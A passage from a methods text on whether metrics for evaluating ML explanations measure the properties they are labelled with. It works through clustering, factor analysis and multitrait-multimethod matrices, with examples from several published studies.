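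In a smaller comparison that came closer to a crossed design, Desai and colleagues examined several bias benchmarks that score gender and race separately. If these benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more.

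One test for whether a benchmark is mislabeled subtracts its average absolute correlation with its current group from its average absolute correlation with a proposed group. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure bias, but it fit better with the reasoning group, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as bias.

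This test could help settle whether weight randomization belongs with faithfulness. The absolute values of the correlations need care because they count strong disagreement as similarity. For example, one bias benchmark fitted better with the knowledge benchmarks partly because it correlated negatively with them. For explanation metrics whose signs are already aligned, it would be better to keep the signs of the correlations. The margin of error should also account for related rows. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models, and an analyst of explanation metrics could resample whole families of explainers, such as all variants of class activation mapping.

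Stronger language models tend to do better on most benchmarks, which raises the correlations in Desai and colleagues' analysis whatever the concept or format. Coarse maps and deliberately bad explainers can similarly raise correlations between explanation metrics. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component, the strongest common pattern in the scores, before comparing pairs, but they didn't do so in this study.

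## Clustering and factor analysis of the metrics

The pairwise regression needs labels before it can start. With clustering and factor analysis, the analyst first finds groups in the correlations, then checks whether they match the property labels or the implementation labels on the coding sheet. This can reveal groupings nobody thought to label. But both techniques tend to show the strongest influence on the scores and hide weaker ones, and factor analysis needs far more rows than most tables of explainers have.

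### Turning correlations into distances

Clustering programs work with distances, so the analyst has to convert each correlation r into a distance. The usual formulas are 1 − r and 1 − |r|, which differ only when a correlation is negative.

Suppose the MoRF and LeRF versions of a deletion test correlate at −0.8. Their distance is 1.8 under 1 − r, close to the maximum of 2, but only 0.2 under 1 − |r|. The right distance depends on whether the analyst has aligned the signs. If the scores are raw areas under the curve, −0.8 means the two versions agree, and 1 − r wrongly puts them far apart. Once the signs are aligned, −0.8 means explainers that score well on one version tend to score badly on the other, and 1 − |r| wrongly clusters the two as if they were interchangeable.

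Aligning the signs and then using 1 − r avoids both mistakes. Using 1 − |r| is still useful because metrics that rank explainers in opposite orders may depend on the same characteristic, such as the coarseness of the maps. But it also makes unrelated metrics look slightly related, since with 12 explainers, two unrelated metrics have an average |r| of about 0.25.

The program starts with each metric in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. A linkage rule defines the distance between clusters that contain several metrics. Single linkage uses the closest pair, complete linkage the most distant pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Suppose deletion with grey pixels is 0.2 from deletion with black pixels and 0.25 from deletion with blur, while black and blur are 0.7 apart. If merging stops at a distance of 0.3, single linkage joins all three because grey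 connects the other two. Average linkage leaves blur out, since its mean distance from black and grey is 0.475.

### What a cluster tree hides

The eight hypothetical metrics of the crossed design show how clusters relate to labels. The effects are 0.3 for a shared property, 0.2 for a shared baseline and 0.1 for shared aggregation. Average linkage on 1 − r first joins the metrics that share both property and baseline, at a distance of 0.45. It then joins these clusters by property at 0.60 and merges everything at 0.80.

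The adjusted Rand index measures how well clusters match a set of labels. It counts the pairs of metrics that both groupings keep together and corrects for chance, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Where the analyst cuts the tree | Match with property | Match with baseline | Match with aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 1.00 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Four clusters | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

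With two clusters, the metrics seem to group purely by property, although the baseline effect is two thirds as large as the property effect. Four clusters match the property and baseline labels equally well. If the sizes of the two effects were swapped, the two clusters would match the baseline labels perfectly instead. The tree places each metric on only one branch, so it doesn't show influences that cut across branches. A clustering that matches the property labels is therefore weak evidence that implementation choices don't matter.

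### A clustering procedure to copy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Table, Many Queries*, clustered metrics for models that generate tables, fill in missing values or predict a column. These metrics do not score explanations, but the same procedure would work with explainers in place of the models:

1. Align the scores so that higher is better. Some metrics have an ideal value in the middle of their range. For example, a classifier that tries to tell real rows from generated ones should score 0.5, so the aligned score is minus the distance from 0.5.
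2. Rank the models within each dataset, using only models that have both scores, and correlate the pooled ranks. This removes the differences between datasets that distort correlations of raw scores.
3. Resample whole datasets, 500 times in this study, to get a margin of error.
4. Cluster with average linkage on 1 − |r| and stop at 0.15, which corresponds to an average absolute correlation of 0.85.
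5. Decide from the definitions which metrics in a cluster can replace one another.

| Task | Metrics | Clusters | Principal components kept | Variance on the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating tables | 29 | 17 | 5 | 53% |
| Filling in missing values | 10 | 8 | 3 | 41% |
| Predicting a category | 10 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| Predicting a number | 5 | 2 | 1 | 86% |

The last step matters because the distance formula uses the absolute value of the correlation, which places metrics with a strong negative correlation close together. For example, one metric gives generated rows a higher score for being new, and another gives them a higher score for covering the range of the real data. The two correlate at −0.97, but Wang and colleagues keep both because they are opposite ends of a trade-off. They consider dropping a metric only if its correlation with another is at least +0.85 and the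 lower end of the margin of error is at least 0.70.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results resemble those for explanation metrics. Two of the metrics test whether a classifier can tell real rows from generated ones, one with logistic regression and the other with a set of decision trees. They correlate at only 0.60, so the choice of classifier has a large effect on the ranking. Noise also created some of the clusters. When Wang and colleagues corrected the correlations for reliability, using three runs with different random seeds, nearly all the metrics for predicting a category merged. Only calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, stayed separate.

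They also recomputed correlations between groups of metrics after leaving out each model in turn. For 12 of the 21 correlations between generating tables and predicting numbers, leaving out one of the nine models could reverse the sign or reduce the correlation to zero. Studies with a dozen explainers should include the same check.

Wang and colleagues found far fewer components than clusters because metrics can share much of their variance without being interchangeable. For example, ten metrics that all correlate with each other at 0.6 remain ten separate clusters at a cutoff of 0.85, yet a single component accounts for 64% of their variance. Factor analysis is used to identify this kind of shared variation.

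### The factor model

Factor analysis tries to account for the correlations with a few unobserved variables. Its equation for metric j is

zⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + λⱼₘFₘ + uⱼ

Here zⱼ is the standardized score, F₁ to Fₘ are the factors, each λ is a loading, and uⱼ is the part of the score that metric j shares with no other metric, including noise. If the factors are uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between two metrics is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For example, two metrics with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a single factor should correlate at 0.40. The sum of a metric's squared loadings is its communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain.

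Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading freely. Confirmatory models, in which the analyst specifies separate factors for properties and implementation choices, belong with the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### Checking suitability

Two checks usually come first. Bartlett's test examines whether the metrics are correlated at all:

χ² = −(n − 1 − (2p + 5)/6) · ln|R|

Here n is the number of rows, p is the number of metrics, and |R| is the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 if the metrics are all uncorrelated and 0 if one of them is an exact combination of others. If a study of 12 explainers found exactly the same correlations as the crossed design, χ² would be 20.7, well below the 41.3 needed for significance at the 5% level, so 12 rows would be too few to show that the metrics are related.

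The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure (KMO) compares ordinary correlations r with partial correlations q, which are what remains between two metrics after removing what they share with the others:

KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σq²)

A value near 1 means that most correlations reflect something several metrics have in common. Researchers usually want at least 0.6, and the crossed design gives 0.71. Passing both checks shows only that the metrics share variance, even if all of that shared variance comes from black pixels.

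### Choosing the number of factors

An eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures how much variance lies along one independent direction, in units of one metric's variance. The eight eigenvalues of the crossed design are 3.15, 1.55, 1.15, 0.75 and four of 0.35. Each of the common rules treats them differently:

- A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in order, and the analyst keeps those before the curve flattens. This one flattens after the fourth.
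- The Kaiser rule keeps eigenvalues above 1, so it keeps three and loses the effect of aggregation.
- Parallel analysis keeps eigenvalues larger than those from random tables of the same size. With thousands of rows, random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so three factors remain. With 12 rows, the two largest random eigenvalues average roughly 2.5 and 1.8, so only one factor remains.

The same correlations can therefore support one, three or four factors. A researcher with 12 explainers who relied on parallel analysis might conclude that all eight metrics measure the same thing.

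### Rotation and reading the loadings

If the analyst keeps two factors in this example, the program first finds one that raises all the scores and another that separates faithfulness from robustness. Rotation then turns the axes to make the loadings easier to read. Varimax, the most common rotation, keeps the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, gives each one a few large loadings and many small ones.

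| | Before rotation: general factor | Before rotation: contrast | After varimax: factor A | After varimax: factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four faithfulness metrics | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Four robustness metrics | 0.57 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The unrotated loadings suggest one general quality with a smaller contrast, while the rotated loadings suggest two nearly separate properties. Both versions predict the same correlations, 0.45 between metrics of the same property and 0.20 between metrics of different properties, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Oblique rotations allow the factors to correlate, which is often more realistic because properties such as faithfulness and robustness may be related.

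The baseline effect is missing from both versions and remains in the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted correlations. Metrics with different properties but the same baseline and aggregation have correlations 0.15 higher than the model predicts, while metrics that share none of these have correlations 0.15 lower. Readers can't see this pattern if only the loadings are published.

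### Why a dozen explainers are too few

The study by Stassin and colleagues covers 14 metrics and 12 explainers, counting the dummy maps. After each column's mean is subtracted, 12 rows can vary in at most 11 independent directions, so a Pearson or Spearman matrix of the 14 metrics has rank at most 11 and at least three zero eigenvalues. Bartlett's test can't be computed because it uses the logarithm of the determinant, which is zero. KMO and the standard maximum-likelihood method require the inverse of the matrix, which doesn't exist.

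Switching to Kendall's τ, which Stassin and colleagues used, can remove the zero eigenvalues because τ compares 66 pairs of explainers. The software may then run without an error, but the sample is still only 12 explainers.

Even when the program runs, factor analysis can find factors in noise. With 12 rows and 14 unrelated metrics, the largest eigenvalue is usually between 3 and 4, about a quarter of the total variance, and around five eigenvalues exceed 1. The Kaiser rule retains factors with eigenvalues above 1, so it would retain about five factors where there are none.

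Using one row for each image-explainer pair solves the rank problem but has the drawbacks of any pooled table. Ranking the explainers within each image first, as Wang and colleagues did within datasets, removes differences between images, but the sample is still 12 explainers.

Near-duplicate metrics are also a problem because they can form a factor of their own. Sparseness and entropy would do this in most image studies, and a third measure of inequality would make that factor look even stronger. Removing near-duplicates before the analysis avoids this.

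### Automatic scores and human ratings together

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, analysed automatic scores and human ratings together. They used the HotpotQA benchmark, in which a system answers a question using parts of ten Wikipedia articles and selects the sentences that support its answer. These sentences, rather than attributions, were the explanations. They studied ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that pairs correct answers with random sentences. For each system, five crowdworkers each rated 25 answers.

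They tried 14 procedures for choosing the number of factors. Four of these, including parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule, gave four factors, which was the most common result. The others gave anything from 1 to 19. Varimax rotation then produced these loadings:

| Factor | Automatic scores | Human measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Four comparisons with the correct answer (0.97 to 0.98) | Answer correctness (0.80) |
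| Supporting sentences | Four comparisons with annotated sentences (0.82 to 0.97), joint exact match (0.58), joint F1 (0.55) | None |
| Explanation ratings | Joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53) | Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), utility (0.63), completion time (0.24) |
| Length | Number of words (0.95), number of sentences (0.95) | None |

Precision is the share of the selected material that is correct, recall is the share of the correct material that the system selected, and F1 combines them. The joint scores multiply the results for the answer by those for the sentences. LocA measures how much of the answer appears inside the selected sentences rather than elsewhere.

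Schuff and colleagues conclude that no automatic explanation score can be associated with a particular human rating. Three automatic scores do share a factor with the ratings, but that factor mixes consistency, usability and utility, so a high joint recall, one of the three, does not show which of these a system is good at. Joint F1, which determines the official ranking, is on the factor with no human ratings.

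Joint F1 may be more closely related to the ratings than the table suggests. The table lists each score's loading on only one factor. Joint F1's loading of 0.55 accounts for 30% of its variance, so it could also load substantially on the ratings factor. It combines joint precision and joint recall, which are both on that factor, and Schuff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between joint F1 and rated consistency.

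The answers factor is the most likely to reflect an underlying property, because it combines human judgement and automatic comparison, which are very different ways to measure correctness. The artificial systems with random answers probably strengthened it, since they score badly on both. Length alone can explain the length factor, as more sentences mean more words. One artificial system also selects every sentence in all ten articles, and such an outlier can produce a near-perfect correlation on its own.

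The other two factors largely group the metrics by how they were measured. The supporting-sentence scores all use the same annotated sentences, and the explanation ratings all come from the same crowdworkers. The two factors might still reflect different properties, such as correctness and helpfulness. Testing this would require an automatic measure of helpfulness and human judgments of whether the selected sentences are correct.

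Another concern is that the analysis covered only 15 systems. If each row of the data held one system's average scores, the correlation matrix of the 20 scores would have at least six zero eigenvalues, which might explain why the 14 procedures disagreed so widely. The structure may also change as new systems appear. When Schuff and colleagues compared successive 12-month periods, the correlation between joint F1 and human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak or negative.

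### A general quality or a halo

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as a higher income that would have secured a loan. After exclusions, 196 people each rated 30 of these explanations on overall satisfaction and seven qualities. This gave 5,880 rows of ratings, enough for a factor analysis.

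The KMO of 0.893 is high. Bartlett's test was also highly significant, but with 5,880 rows an average correlation of only 0.016 would be enough for that. A scree plot suggested three factors, and varimax gave these loadings:

| Rated quality | Factor 1 (40.5% of variance) | Factor 2 (16.4%) | Factor 3 (9.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
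| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Understandability | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Complexity | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

Factor 2 reflects almost entirely understandability, which the researchers included mainly to identify people who struggled with the English. Factor 3 explains less variance than a single rating contributes. The remaining factor is broad, and five of the seven qualities have high loadings on it.

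The scale may explain why complexity is missing from that factor. It runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Explanations at either extreme tended to get low satisfaction ratings, and a linear correlation can miss that pattern. Domnich and colleagues conclude that complexity seems independent of the other ratings. Before accepting that, an analyst should replace each complexity score with the negative of its distance from 0, as Wang and colleagues do for metrics with an ideal value in the middle.

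The broad factor could be a real general quality that some explanations have more of than others, or it could be a halo effect, in which a person's overall impression of an explanation influences all their ratings of it. Someone who likes a suggestion may call it feasible, fair and trustworthy without considering each quality separately.

An explanation's general quality and a rater's own impression of it can produce the same correlations between ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of the explanation's general quality G, the rater's impression H, and a part specific to the quality rated, all uncorrelated with one another. When one person rates both trust and feasibility, the two ratings share G and H, so their covariance is var(G) + var(H). Factor analysis uses only this total, so it can't separate var(G) from var(H), whatever the rotation or number of factors.

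Ratings from different people can partly separate G from H, because one person's trust rating and another person's feasibility rating of the same explanation share G but not H. The published loadings imply a correlation of 0.68 between trust and feasibility. If the correlation across different raters were 0.30, more than half of the 0.68 would come from the raters. The existing data would be enough for this comparison, since all 196 people rated the same 30 explanations. Domnich and colleagues also found that some people generally gave high ratings and others low ones, which raises the correlations in a pooled table even without a halo.

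An impression that all raters share would still count as G. For example, everyone might rate a well-written explanation highly on every quality. To rule this out, a study needs a measure other than ratings, such as a test of whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

### Eight qualities rated by a language model

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) prompted a language model, GPT-5.4, to take the role of a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rate explanations of tabular models on eight qualities. The correlations come from 9,988 sets of ratings of text-only explanations.

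Clarity, simplicity and interpretability correlated strongly with one another, as did faithfulness and transparency. Actionability, or how well an explanation supports a decision, correlated more weakly with the rest. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues take this as evidence that the qualities are related but distinct. Their figures for what influenced each rating suggest another explanation:

| Rated quality | Variance explained by the assigned role | Variance explained by the explainer |
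|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 71% | 19% |
| Interpretability | 63% | 14% |
| Clarity | 60% | 11% |
| Actionability | 47% | 32% |
| Trust calibration | 30% | 52% |
| Task adequacy | 21% | 65% |
| Faithfulness | 7% | 87% |
| Transparency | 4% | 81% |

One group of correlated qualities depends most on the role, and the other depends most on the explainer. If the roles rank in the same order on simplicity and clarity, differences between roles alone produce a correlation of about 0.65, the square root of 0.711 × 0.596. The same calculation for explainers gives up to 0.84 between faithfulness and transparency. The pattern could therefore appear even if the qualities were unrelated among explanations by one explainer for one role. The role is part of the prompt, which is an implementation choice, so the grouping of clarity, simplicity and interpretability may result more from the measurement method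 than from the explanations. Computing the correlations separately for each role would test this.

The prompt also named the explainer, so the language model may have rated SHAP as faithful partly because of SHAP's reputation. That would affect the faithfulness and transparency ratings together. Giving the model the same explanations without the explainer's name would show how much the name matters.

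Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings with computed metrics for SHAP and LIME. The ratings correlated at −0.13 with a MoRF deletion score, a faithfulness metric for which higher is better, but at 0.66 to 0.75 with three measures of stability under small changes to the input. They note that SHAP generally had higher stability and higher faithfulness ratings than LIME, so the difference between the two explainers may account for much of the correlation with stability.

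They also compared the model's ratings with those of 48 people. The correlation was 0.69 across 32 combinations of explanation and quality. But these combinations cover only four explanations, and the correlations within a single quality ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1.00 for simplicity. The overall correlation may mainly reflect that people and the model both rate explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness in making decisions.

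### Two factors derived from theory

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) derives two factors mathematically instead of estimating them from a score table. The derivation starts with a matrix for one image, with a row for each pixel and a column for each of the model's outputs, such as "cat" and "dog". Each column holds the attribution for one output, rescaled to add up to 1. Multiplying this matrix by a list of output values gives the explanation for that combination of outputs.

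A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the matrix into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Two measures follow:

- **Stability** is 1/σ₁. The largest singular value limits how much the explainer can amplify the output values, because the explanation's length is at most σ₁ times theirs. A small σ₁ therefore prevents large, noisy attributions.
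- **Sensitivity** is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). If every singular value except σ₁ is zero, the explanations for all outputs are the same map at different strengths, and cannot show what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Their product is the combined score, which is never below 1. An example with two pixels and two classes shows how the measures behave:

| Attribution for each class | σ₁, σ₂ | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined |
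|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to each pixel | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to the class's own pixel, 0 to the other | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 to the class's own pixel, −2 to the other | 5, 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The explanation in the middle row separates the classes without large cancelling values and gets the best combined score. The last row has the highest sensitivity only because its attributions are large, which shows that sensitivity alone is a poor measure of explanation quality.

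Maeß and colleagues also show how an explainer's settings affect stability. LRP's parameter γ gives positive contributions more weight. At each layer, the explanation's total absolute size can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 2c/(1 − c + γ), where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive input at any active neuron in the layer. With c = 0.9, raising γ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the limit from 19 to 5.5. The limits of successive layers multiply, so a small increase in γ can remove a lot of noise from a deep network's explanations. If γ is too high, the maps for different classes become similar.

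They tested the theory on 100 images each from MNIST and ImageNet by varying γ for LRP and the amount of added noise for SmoothGrad. For each metric, they recorded the setting with the best score:

| Explainer and dataset | Combined score | Pixel-flipping | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (γ), ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LRP (γ), MNIST | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad (noise), ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
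| SmoothGrad (noise), MNIST | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

For LRP, all three metrics give their best scores at intermediate values of γ, which Maeß and colleagues interpret as support for a trade-off between stability and sensitivity. But the best values differ by up to a factor of seven. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping and entropy both give their best scores at γ = 0.30, the value that Maeß and colleagues use to illustrate an explanation with too little sensitivity. For SmoothGrad, entropy is best with the least smoothing, while the combined score is best with much more. Maeß and colleagues conclude that these metrics partly reflect the two factors but differ in which settings they rate best.

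The entropy results also make that metric hard to label. Entropy rises when noise spreads over an image, but also when a smooth map spreads relevance over too many pixels, so a high value can reflect a lack of either stability or sensitivity. Entropy can also miss noise. SmoothGrad with little smoothing had low entropy because its strongest noise fell on a few pixels. A correlation between entropy and another metric could therefore come from stability, sensitivity or the concentration of the map.

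The two theoretical factors may not appear as two factors in a score table. Sensitivity equals the combined score divided by stability, and the median combined scores at the best settings were only 1.00 to 1.31. With 1,000 classes, the maximum would be about 32. Since the combined score hardly varied, sensitivity was close to 1/stability, and the two would rank most settings in nearly opposite orders. An exploratory factor analysis would then produce one factor, on which stability and sensitivity load with opposite signs.

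The theory could still help to interpret correlations between metrics. An analyst could compute stability and sensitivity for each explainer, remove their influence from the other scores, and recompute the correlation matrix. If pixel-flipping and entropy were correlated before this step but not after it, stability and sensitivity would explain the correlation.

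## Applying the multitrait-multimethod matrix

After an exploratory factor analysis, the analyst has to guess whether a factor reflects a property or an implementation choice. The multitrait-multimethod matrix builds that distinction into the study design. The researcher measures each of several properties with each of several methods, then compares correlations between metrics that share a property with correlations between metrics that share a method. For explanation metrics, a method is an implementation choice such as the baseline value.

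### Four kinds of correlation

The design comes from psychology, where the properties are called traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score depends on both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. Separating these influences requires at least two traits and two methods.

One of their examples covers knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each tested with both verbal and pictorial questions. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

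| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The matrix contains four kinds of cell:

| What the two measurements share | Campbell and Fiske's name | Values here |
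|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Reliability diagonal | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Trait only | Validity diagonal | 0.61 and 0.51 |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.45 and 0.49 |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading these cells:

1. The correlations on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
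2. Each of them should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measurements that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. The test of technical facts meets the first two, although 0.51 is barely above 0.49. It fails the third, because mechanical and electrical scores from the same kind of question correlate more strongly than scores for one subject from different kinds of question. The fourth can't be checked because it requires a pattern of correlations, and two traits give only a single correlation.

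The published data that Campbell and Fiske examined often failed the third criterion. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

### What the loadings imply

A simple factor model shows what to expect in each cell. Suppose every metric has a loading of a on its property and b on its method, and the rest of its score is noise. Any two properties correlate at c, while the methods are uncorrelated with each other and with the properties. The correlations are then as follows:

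| What the two metrics share | Formula | a = 0.5, b = 0.7, c = 0.2 | a = 0.8, b = 0.4, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property only | a² | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Method only | c·a² + b² | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Neither | c·a² | 0.05 | 0.13 |

With the first set of loadings, method has a stronger effect than property, so metrics that share a baseline value agree more than metrics that measure the same property. The second set gives the opposite result.

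The formulas also show that metrics can fail the third criterion even without a strong method effect. The criterion requires b² to be smaller than (1 − c)·a², which becomes harder to satisfy as the properties become more closely related. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the last column while the method loading stays at 0.4, metrics that share only a method correlate at 0.67, above the 0.64 for metrics that share only a property.

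Methods are often related too. Black and dark grey pixels, for example, probably distort an image in similar ways. If the methods correlate at d, this adds d·b² to the correlation between any two metrics with different methods. With the first set of loadings and d = 0.5, metrics that share only a property correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.25, so the similarity between methods would make convergent validity look twice as good. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise choosing methods that are as independent as possible, and judging the validity diagonal by how far it rises above the cells that share neither trait nor method. That difference is a²(1 − c), which does not depend on d.

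The formulas also work in reverse. In the test of technical facts, the average correlation is 0.56 for a shared trait, 0.635 for a shared method and 0.47 for neither, and the average reliability is 0.77. Something common to all four tests therefore accounts for 61% of the reliable variance (0.47/0.77), the question format for another 21% ((0.635 − 0.47)/0.77) and the subject matter for 12% ((0.56 − 0.47)/0.77). These figures almost exactly match estimates by the psychologist P. E. Vernon that Campbell and Fiske quote.

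They point out that the 61% has no clear interpretation. It could reflect general technical competence or the multiple-choice format that all four tests used. A matrix of deletion tests would be ambiguous in the same way, because a large common component could reflect good explanations or a bias in every test toward coarse maps.

### Ratings of generated text

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to the evaluation of text generation. They used 1,700 summaries that 17 models had generated from news articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

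They built one matrix with the three experts as methods. In another, the methods were the experts' combined judgement and two versions of G-Eval, which prompts a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) to rate the text. Averaging their published Kendall correlations by type of cell gives this comparison:

| What the two ratings share | Three experts | Experts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.70 | 0.62 |
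| Rater only | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.59 |

In the experts' matrix, ratings of two different qualities correlate no more strongly when they come from the same expert than when they come from different experts, so there is no sign of a halo effect in individual experts.

Xiao and colleagues were concerned about coherence and relevance, because each expert's ratings of the two correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. But one expert's coherence ratings also correlated with another's relevance ratings, at 0.65 on average, so individual rating habits don't explain the overlap. Either coherent summaries tend to be relevant, or all three experts confused the two qualities in the same way, perhaps because of their instructions.

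The results are much worse when language models are among the methods. Ratings of different qualities by the same rater correlated on average at 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for GPT-4, compared with 0.52 for the experts. GPT-4's coherence ratings correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with their fluency ratings and also with their relevance ratings. A researcher who looked only at the 0.65 correlation might conclude that GPT-4 measures coherence reasonably well.

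The result also depends on how different the methods are. Three experts with the same instructions and rating scale are close to repetitions of one method. In their matrix, different raters' scores for the same quality correlate 0.21 higher than their scores for different qualities, but the difference is only 0.04 when the language models are included. A study of explanation metrics could similarly exaggerate discriminant validity by treating black, grey and white pixels as three different methods.

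### Concept-based explanations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for explanations of a language model's internal concepts. A concept is a pattern in the model's internal state, such as the activity of one neuron or one sparse autoencoder feature. In the simplest case, a concept is a direction v, and its strength in internal state h is the dot product vᵀh.

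Their faithfulness metrics change the internal state and measure the effect on the model's output. GRAD moves the state a tiny distance in the direction of the concept. ABL removes the concept with the smallest possible change:

h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv)·v

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 1), then h′ = (−0.5, 0.5), and the strength of the concept falls from 7 to 0. Li and colleagues measured the effect on the output in four ways: the change in training loss (Loss), the difference between the two sets of output probabilities (Div), the change in the predicted token's score (PClass), and the change in the correct token's score (TClass). They left out GRAD with Div because it was too slow to compute, so seven faithfulness metrics remained.

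Readability is how easily a person can understand a concept. Six readability metrics score how similar the tokens in a list are. The input-side list contains the tokens most strongly associated with the concept, and the output-side list contains the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. UCI and UMass use how often tokens occur together in text, while EmbDist and EmbCos compare their embeddings by distance and by angle. The seventh metric, LLM-Score, uses GPT-4 to describe the concept and then predict from that description where the concept will be active.

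The rows were 200 concepts, half of them neurons and half sparse autoencoder features, from the middle layer of a small language model called Pythia-70M. Li and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.9, which removed four of the 14 metrics:

| Property | Metrics kept | Metrics dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | GRAD-PClass, GRAD-TClass, ABL-Loss, ABL-Div, ABL-PClass, ABL-TClass | GRAD-Loss |
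| Readability, input side | IN-EmbDist, IN-EmbCos | IN-UCI, IN-UMass, LLM-Score |
| Readability, output side | OUT-EmbDist, OUT-EmbCos | None |

LLM-Score varied too much when they ran it twice on the same concepts. The other three varied too much between batches of text. The remaining ten metrics had these Kendall correlations:

| Pairs of metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two faithfulness metrics | About 0.5 on average |
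| Two readability metrics on the same side | Moderate |
| Input readability and output readability | Below 0.15 |
| Faithfulness and readability | 0.0 to 0.3 |

The results were similar in two other layers and in GPT-2, with differences usually below 0.1.

### Which criteria the concept metrics meet

The concept metrics meet the first two criteria on average, because faithfulness metrics correlate moderately with one another and more strongly than they do with readability metrics. The third criterion can't be tested between faithfulness and readability, because no method measures both. Li and colleagues don't explicitly define a method, but for faithfulness it is the perturbation and the output difference, while the readability metrics use formulas for comparing words. The low correlations between the two properties therefore fit both accounts of how metrics group, since the metrics differ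 in method as well as property.

Faithfulness metrics that used the same perturbation or the same output difference agreed more than those that shared neither. ABL changes the internal state more when a concept is very active, whichever output difference the researcher uses, while GRAD moves the state by the same tiny distance for every concept. PClass and TClass produce identical numbers whenever the model predicts the correct token.

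Some of the correlation between faithfulness and readability may come from pooling two kinds of concept, neurons and sparse autoencoder features. The features scored better than the neurons on every metric that Li and colleagues compared. If the gap were one standard deviation on two otherwise unrelated metrics, pooling equal numbers of neurons and features would produce a Pearson correlation of 0.2. Separate matrices for neurons and features would avoid this.

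Readability has a small but complete crossing if its input and output sides count as two properties, since EmbDist and EmbCos each measure both. Metrics for the same side correlate moderately, while metrics for different sides correlate below 0.15 even when they use the same formula, so the third criterion is met. However, both formulas on one side compare the same list of tokens, which makes some agreement inevitable.

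Human ratings are a more independent method. Three people rated the readability of each side from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues report these Spearman correlations:

| Automatic metric | Human rating of input side | Human rating of output side |
|---|---|---|
| IN-EmbCos | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| OUT-EmbCos | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| IN-EmbDist | 0.26 | 0.16 |
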